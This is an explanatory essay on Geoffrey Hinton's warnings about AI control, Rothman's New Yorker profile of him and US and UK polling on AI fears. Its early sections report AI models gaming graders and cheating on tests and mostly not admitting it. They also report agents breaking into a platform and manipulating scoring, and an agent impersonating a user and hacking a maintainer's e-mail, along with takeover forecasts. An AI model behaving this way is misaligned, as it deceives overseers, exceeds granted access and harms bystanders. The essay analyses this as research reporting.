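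The researchers also tried preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model chose the grader's preference increasingly often during training, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. On two of the four main sets, the rise was small and the evidence mixed. Højmark and colleagues also tested a smaller OpenAI model before and after training that taught it to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

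The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the one OpenAI released. Training a model on thousands of false documents may also change more than the intended belief. Even so, the result is relevant to the fifth premise. Hinton said on the radio that whatever goals AI systems have "were given to them by us", but nobody at OpenAI set out to give o3 the goal of pleasing its grader. The model seems to have picked this up because pleasing the grader scores well in almost any task. That makes LeCun's "relatively easy" look optimistic for models trained this way. It also makes Rothman's comparison with ants more apt, since training is a form of selection and can favour a strategy that nobody chose.

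Pleasing a grader is very different from seeking control. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that treats approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Hinton's argument is about the second kind, but their method cannot tell the two apart, so the experiment by itself is only evidence about gaming tests.

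The line is less clear outside the laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) adds that the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers, to understand and manipulate the scoring.

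Another case comes closest to Hinton's fourth premise. Field reports it from a lecture by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In an evaluation by the same UK institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project to complete its task. The project's human maintainer stood in the way, so the agent posed as a second, ordinary user to argue that the code was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's e-mail. The system adopted persuasion and unauthorized access as subgoals, much as Hinton had predicted, but it sought control over only one person's decision and one account, for one task. Neither this case nor the Hugging Face break-in is evidence of a system trying to gain lasting power over people in general.

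Both are awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the agents took access that nobody had granted them. But *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. One would expect this if cheating is an engineering problem, but also if the models have learned that graders now punish cheating. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment like the one on o3.

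### What Hinton thinks people should do

In 2023 Hinton had no solution and said, "I have no advice." When Rothman asked why people don't just unplug AI, he said it was not unreasonable to think they would be better off without it, as they might have been without fossil fuels. But he was sure it would not happen, because AI was too useful in medicine, and too useful to countries that wanted autonomous weapons, for any of them to give it up. With climate change, he said, people at least know what the solution looks like.

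For similar reasons, Hinton had declined to sign an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Hinton told Rothman that China was not going to stop for six months. Rothman describes the letter as calling for a pause in research, which is too broad, because the signatories said that other AI development could continue.

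Hinton compared the wish to stop AI with a first reaction to cancer, which is to ask how to cut it out. Two of his wives had died of cancer, and he told Rothman that there were two approaches to AI, denial and stoicism. The comparison is moving, but it assumes that AI development can't be stopped. Whether that is true depends on governments and companies, so an analogy with cancer can't settle it. Stoicism makes sense when a tumour is inoperable, but Hinton's second wife, Rosalind, at first refused surgery and trusted in homeopathy, so in her case denial meant not cutting the cancer out.

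On 30 May 2023, months before the profile appeared, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton was one of the first to sign it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. The statement did not commit anyone to stopping anything, so signing it was consistent with his refusal that spring.

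At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He said that intelligent agents would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and that trying to keep them submissive would fail. A baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts.

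Hinton accepts most of the subgoal argument here but tries to avoid its conclusion by making the fifth premise false. A mother who could easily overpower her child does not want to. But babies control their mothers only in a limited sense, by crying until someone comes, and mothers make nearly all the important decisions. People might therefore be safe under such an arrangement without being in charge. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, disagreed with the framing for a related reason and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what he himself had advocated for years, with empathy and submission to humans as built-in guardrails. The two men are closer on this than they were in the profile, and now disagree mostly about how hard such an AI will be to build. The o3 experiment suggests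 one difficulty, because a model that graders reward for seeming to care may learn only how to appear caring to them.

In October 2025 Hinton went further and signed another Future of Life Institute statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. He had turned down a six-month pause but now backed a ban with no end date. The ban was narrower than the pause, since it would not apply to most AI.

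His old objection about China also applies to the ban. He had partly answered it in Shanghai that July, when he argued that countries that compete over everything else would still cooperate to stop AI from taking over, as the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to avoid nuclear war. This is a good reason to expect countries to share safety methods, but a weaker reason to expect a ban to hold, because a country might secretly break it in the hope of gaining an advantage.

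Hinton returned to the subject in November 2026, at a three-evening lecture series in Toronto named after him. According to Field, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He compared humans supervising it to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He also said that a system trained to give answers people like may not pursue the goals they intended, a distinction that Højmark and colleagues had measured.

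Christiano made the most alarming forecast of the week. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and being the ones who "call the shots", while anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Hinton gave his own best-known estimate to the BBC in December 2024, a 10 to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. The two estimates are for different outcomes, since people could lose control and survive.

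In TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, Hinton still wonders whether people should ever have developed AI. On the radio in 2023, he told smart young people to think hard about the problem. By 2026, he was also due to warn European leaders about superintelligence at an informal summit of the European Council, according to Sanganee's *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (2026).

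## How does the profile present Hinton, and did it change public opinion?

By November 2023, Hinton had been telling journalists about these dangers for six months. Rothman spends only a few paragraphs of his roughly 10,000-word article on the argument about control, and most of the rest on how networks learn and on Hinton's life. Rothman told Scanlan that he hoped to write "a humanist piece" that anyone could read.

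### Four nights on the island

Rothman had trained as a literary scholar, so he prepared by reading histories of AI and buying a textbook on deep learning. He then found that he needed an online course in linear algebra to understand the textbook's notation. Rothman said in the WNYC Studios programme that Hinton quizzed him on the philosophy of mind during their first conversation. On the island, Hinton was reluctant to explain the Boltzmann machine because he worried that a simplified account would mislead Rothman, who would then mislead his readers.

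Rothman stayed four nights and did all his interviews with Hinton there, apart from a short video call beforehand. He waited until afterwards to talk to other people, because he wanted to meet Hinton as a human being before hearing about him as a technologist. He spoke to about a dozen people on background, so their answers informed the article but aren't quoted in it. The only other AI researchers he interviewed and quoted are LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. He told Scanlan that he wanted to avoid "talking-head syndrome".

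The portrait is vivid, but most of the life story rests on what Hinton remembers. When Scanlan asked whether he could verify a remark by Hinton's father, Rothman said he had heard it from Hinton. The magazine's fact-checkers did speak to Hinton's sister about something she had said, but they didn't catch the wrong date for the Turing Award, which was easy to check.

### The dragonfly, the tree and the canoe

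Rothman makes part of his argument through images. Early in the visit, Hinton takes a dead dragonfly out of a kitchen cupboard and explains that its larva was a monster that lived under water, turned into soup and became a dragonfly. The larva stands for the data used to train a network, and the dragonfly for the AI that results. "It started as one thing, and it's become something else," Hinton says. Rothman told Scanlan he knew almost immediately that he would end the article's first section there, and he considers the comparison Hinton's most important argument.

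Hinton is wrong about dragonflies, which is surprising because his father was an entomologist who named a stage of metamorphosis. A caterpillar largely dissolves inside its chrysalis, but a dragonfly has no such stage. Its larva grows through a series of moults and already has legs, eyes and the beginnings of wings. The butterfly, which Hinton also mentions, would have been a better example. Either insect shows that a thing can differ greatly from what it came from, but that doesn't establish whether a language model is intelligent.

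The tree is a better image. Hinton fells a cedar about twenty feet tall by making a few V-shaped cuts and letting gravity bring it down. Rothman told Scanlan that the scene reminded him of pruning connections in a network, and of setting up a process and letting it run. Later in the article he writes that researchers training a network could likewise make cuts here and there but then had to wait. This is accurate, since developers choose the data and the formula for the error, and the training sets the weights. The image also helps explain how a system might end up with a goal nobody gave it. But Hinton first checked which way the cedar was leaning and could predict roughly where it would fall, which he thinks nobody can do with AI.

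Hinton uses the deaths of two of his wives as examples of denial and stoicism. Rosalind was convinced until the end that she would recover. Jackie studied the survival statistics with him before choosing her treatment, and lived for three years when doctors had given her one or two. Hinton told Rothman that all this was "quite relevant to artificial intelligence". It helps readers understand why he talks so calmly about a danger he has no solution for. But they read about his stoicism before the profile gives any reason why people can't stop AI, so it is easy to accept his resignation as wisdom.

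Rothman also uses Hinton's grief to lead into the question of whether machines have feelings. Hinton believes they can. In his view, "I feel angry" is shorthand for saying that the speaker would do something aggressive if nothing held them back. He recalls a robot in 1973 that could recognize toy blocks only when they lay apart. When given a pile, it hit the blocks, scattering them across the table, and Hinton says anyone would call a person who did that frustrated. Rothman sums up this frustration as wanting what you can't have. In the next lines, Hinton says the cottage is sometimes a sad place because Jackie loved it and isn't there.

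The transition is beautiful, but it makes the case for the robot's frustration look stronger than it is. A programmer could give a robot the rule "if you can't tell the blocks apart, hit the pile", and by Hinton's definition it would be frustrated whether or not it felt anything. Rothman seems to have doubts too. On his way out, he looks at a canoe that Jackie restored and nobody has used since her first trip in it, and wonders whether an AI that could picture such a house would need it.

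### Who is missing

Bengio appears in the profile as an expert on intuition and on words such as "thinking". Rothman doesn't mention that Bengio had come to share Hinton's fears, although Lambert had reported it that June in the New Statesman article *A warning from the godfathers of AI*. Readers hear LeCun disagree with Hinton, and the only other worried technologist named is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was selling the technology. This makes Hinton look more isolated among scientists than he was.

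Rothman also leaves out critics who are mainly concerned with the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, does not appear. Rothman gives job losses one sentence. He writes that ImageNet's creators had to sort millions of photographs "by hand", but does not mention that tens of thousands of online workers did the sorting. The same issue did include an article by Eyal Press on facial recognition in policing. Talking about it on the radio, Rothman warned that police officers and doctors may find it hard to contradict a computer that appears objective.

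Such critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments published in PNAS in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. Rothman's choice of subject therefore probably didn't make his readers care less about policing or bias, though they learned little about either from him.

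### Hinton's year in the news

Hinton was already famous when Rothman's profile came out. His departure from Google made the front page of the New York Times on 2 May 2023, and Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* reports that he received more than a thousand interview requests over the following months. He appeared on CNN, the BBC and 60 Minutes. Lambert's long profile came out in June, and Toronto Life published its own late in the year.

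Politicians also wanted to hear from Hinton. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, talked with him over dinner for two and a half hours, and Hinton briefed a dozen of the British prime minister's advisers at Downing Street. According to Toronto Life, the dinner partly informed Canada's voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, a fairly specific effect of Hinton's warnings that came before the profile. Toronto Life also links a call from the European Commission to new AI safeguards in the General Data Protection Regulation, but it is less reliable here, because the Commission's main AI rules were in a separate law, the AI Act, which it had proposed in 2021.

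Toronto Life presents Hinton differently. He accepts a speech in Las Vegas because it has the highest fee, and jokes at dinner that the most exciting opportunity in AI is "That it will kill us all." When a former colleague worries about his legacy, he replies that the best thing to do with a good reputation is to squander it. Rothman's Hinton is also funny, but Rothman mostly shows him on the island, recalling his past, and presents his public campaign mainly through e-mails arriving on a laptop.

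The New Yorker put the profile online on 13 November. Four days later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and the struggle over his job dominated AI news for most of the next week. The profile still reached people in other forms. The magazine's editor, David Remnick, interviewed Rothman about it on the radio and played recordings of Hinton, and Scanlan annotated it for other journalists as an example of good craft. Neither is evidence that the profile changed public opinion.

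### Did people become more worried?

Concern about AI rose sharply in the United States in 2023, but the rise came too early for the profile to have caused it. Pew Research Center (2026) has published results from six rounds of a survey question about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel.

| Survey | More excited than concerned | Equally both | More concerned than excited |
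|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

The 2021 wording was slightly different, and the latest survey had 3,488 respondents. Concern rose 14 points between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and early August 2023, more than three months before the profile, and it has hardly changed since.

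Hinton's warnings could have contributed to that jump, but so could other events in the same eight months: the rapid spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. These surveys can't separate their effects. The question also doesn't mention AI taking control. Many people may have been thinking about work, since job loss was already among the top reasons for concern in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

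The polling company YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", which is closer to Hinton's fear. YouGov (2023) put this question to a very large sample four weeks before Hinton's departure made the news, and asked it again a week after the profile appeared. The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and the later ones come from YouGov's 2025 polling and YouGov (2026).

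| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Hinton's campaign, the extinction statement and the profile all came between the first two polls. Concern fell by three points between those polls, about as much as chance alone could produce, and was lower still a year later. But the first poll came after the pause letter, so respondents may already have been alarmed.

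YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which people sign up to themselves. Roser (2026) excludes such polls from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* because they can be badly biased. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under thirty agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's randomly recruited panel. A panel with a steady bias can still show changes over time, but YouGov's questionnaires also changed. The question was the last of three in April 2023 and number thirty in 2026, after a long list of other possible harms. The dip in 2024 may therefore be partly due to method.

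The wording of a question can also change a poll's result considerably. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that September. It asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is much easier to agree with than the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. The 27-point gap between this figure and YouGov's 46% therefore doesn't measure a rise in fear.

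The best sign that expert warnings affected the public comes from Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden rise in the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had been asking for six years. YouGov linked the rise to ChatGPT and to the extinction statement, which Hinton had signed. This explanation is plausible but inferred from timing, and the two possible causes came within months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

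American liberals have become much more worried since then. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that their concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while conservatives' concern barely changed, from 45% to 44%. One magazine article is unlikely to have caused a 19-point change among tens of millions of people, even though The New Yorker's readers are mostly liberal. Concern in the whole population was also lower a year after the profile than before it. To measure the profile's effect, researchers would have to compare people who had read it with similar people who had not, and none of these polls does that.

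Rothman did describe how working on the profile changed his own mind. He said on the radio that he used to think AI was "just statistics". Hinton's view of the danger had "freaked me out personally", but he came away more impressed by what the technology can do. When Remnick asked whether its benefits outweigh the threat to humanity, Rothman answered, "I think it's worth it." He reasoned that people smart enough to build AI can hopefully control it, though Hinton had told him that nobody knows how.
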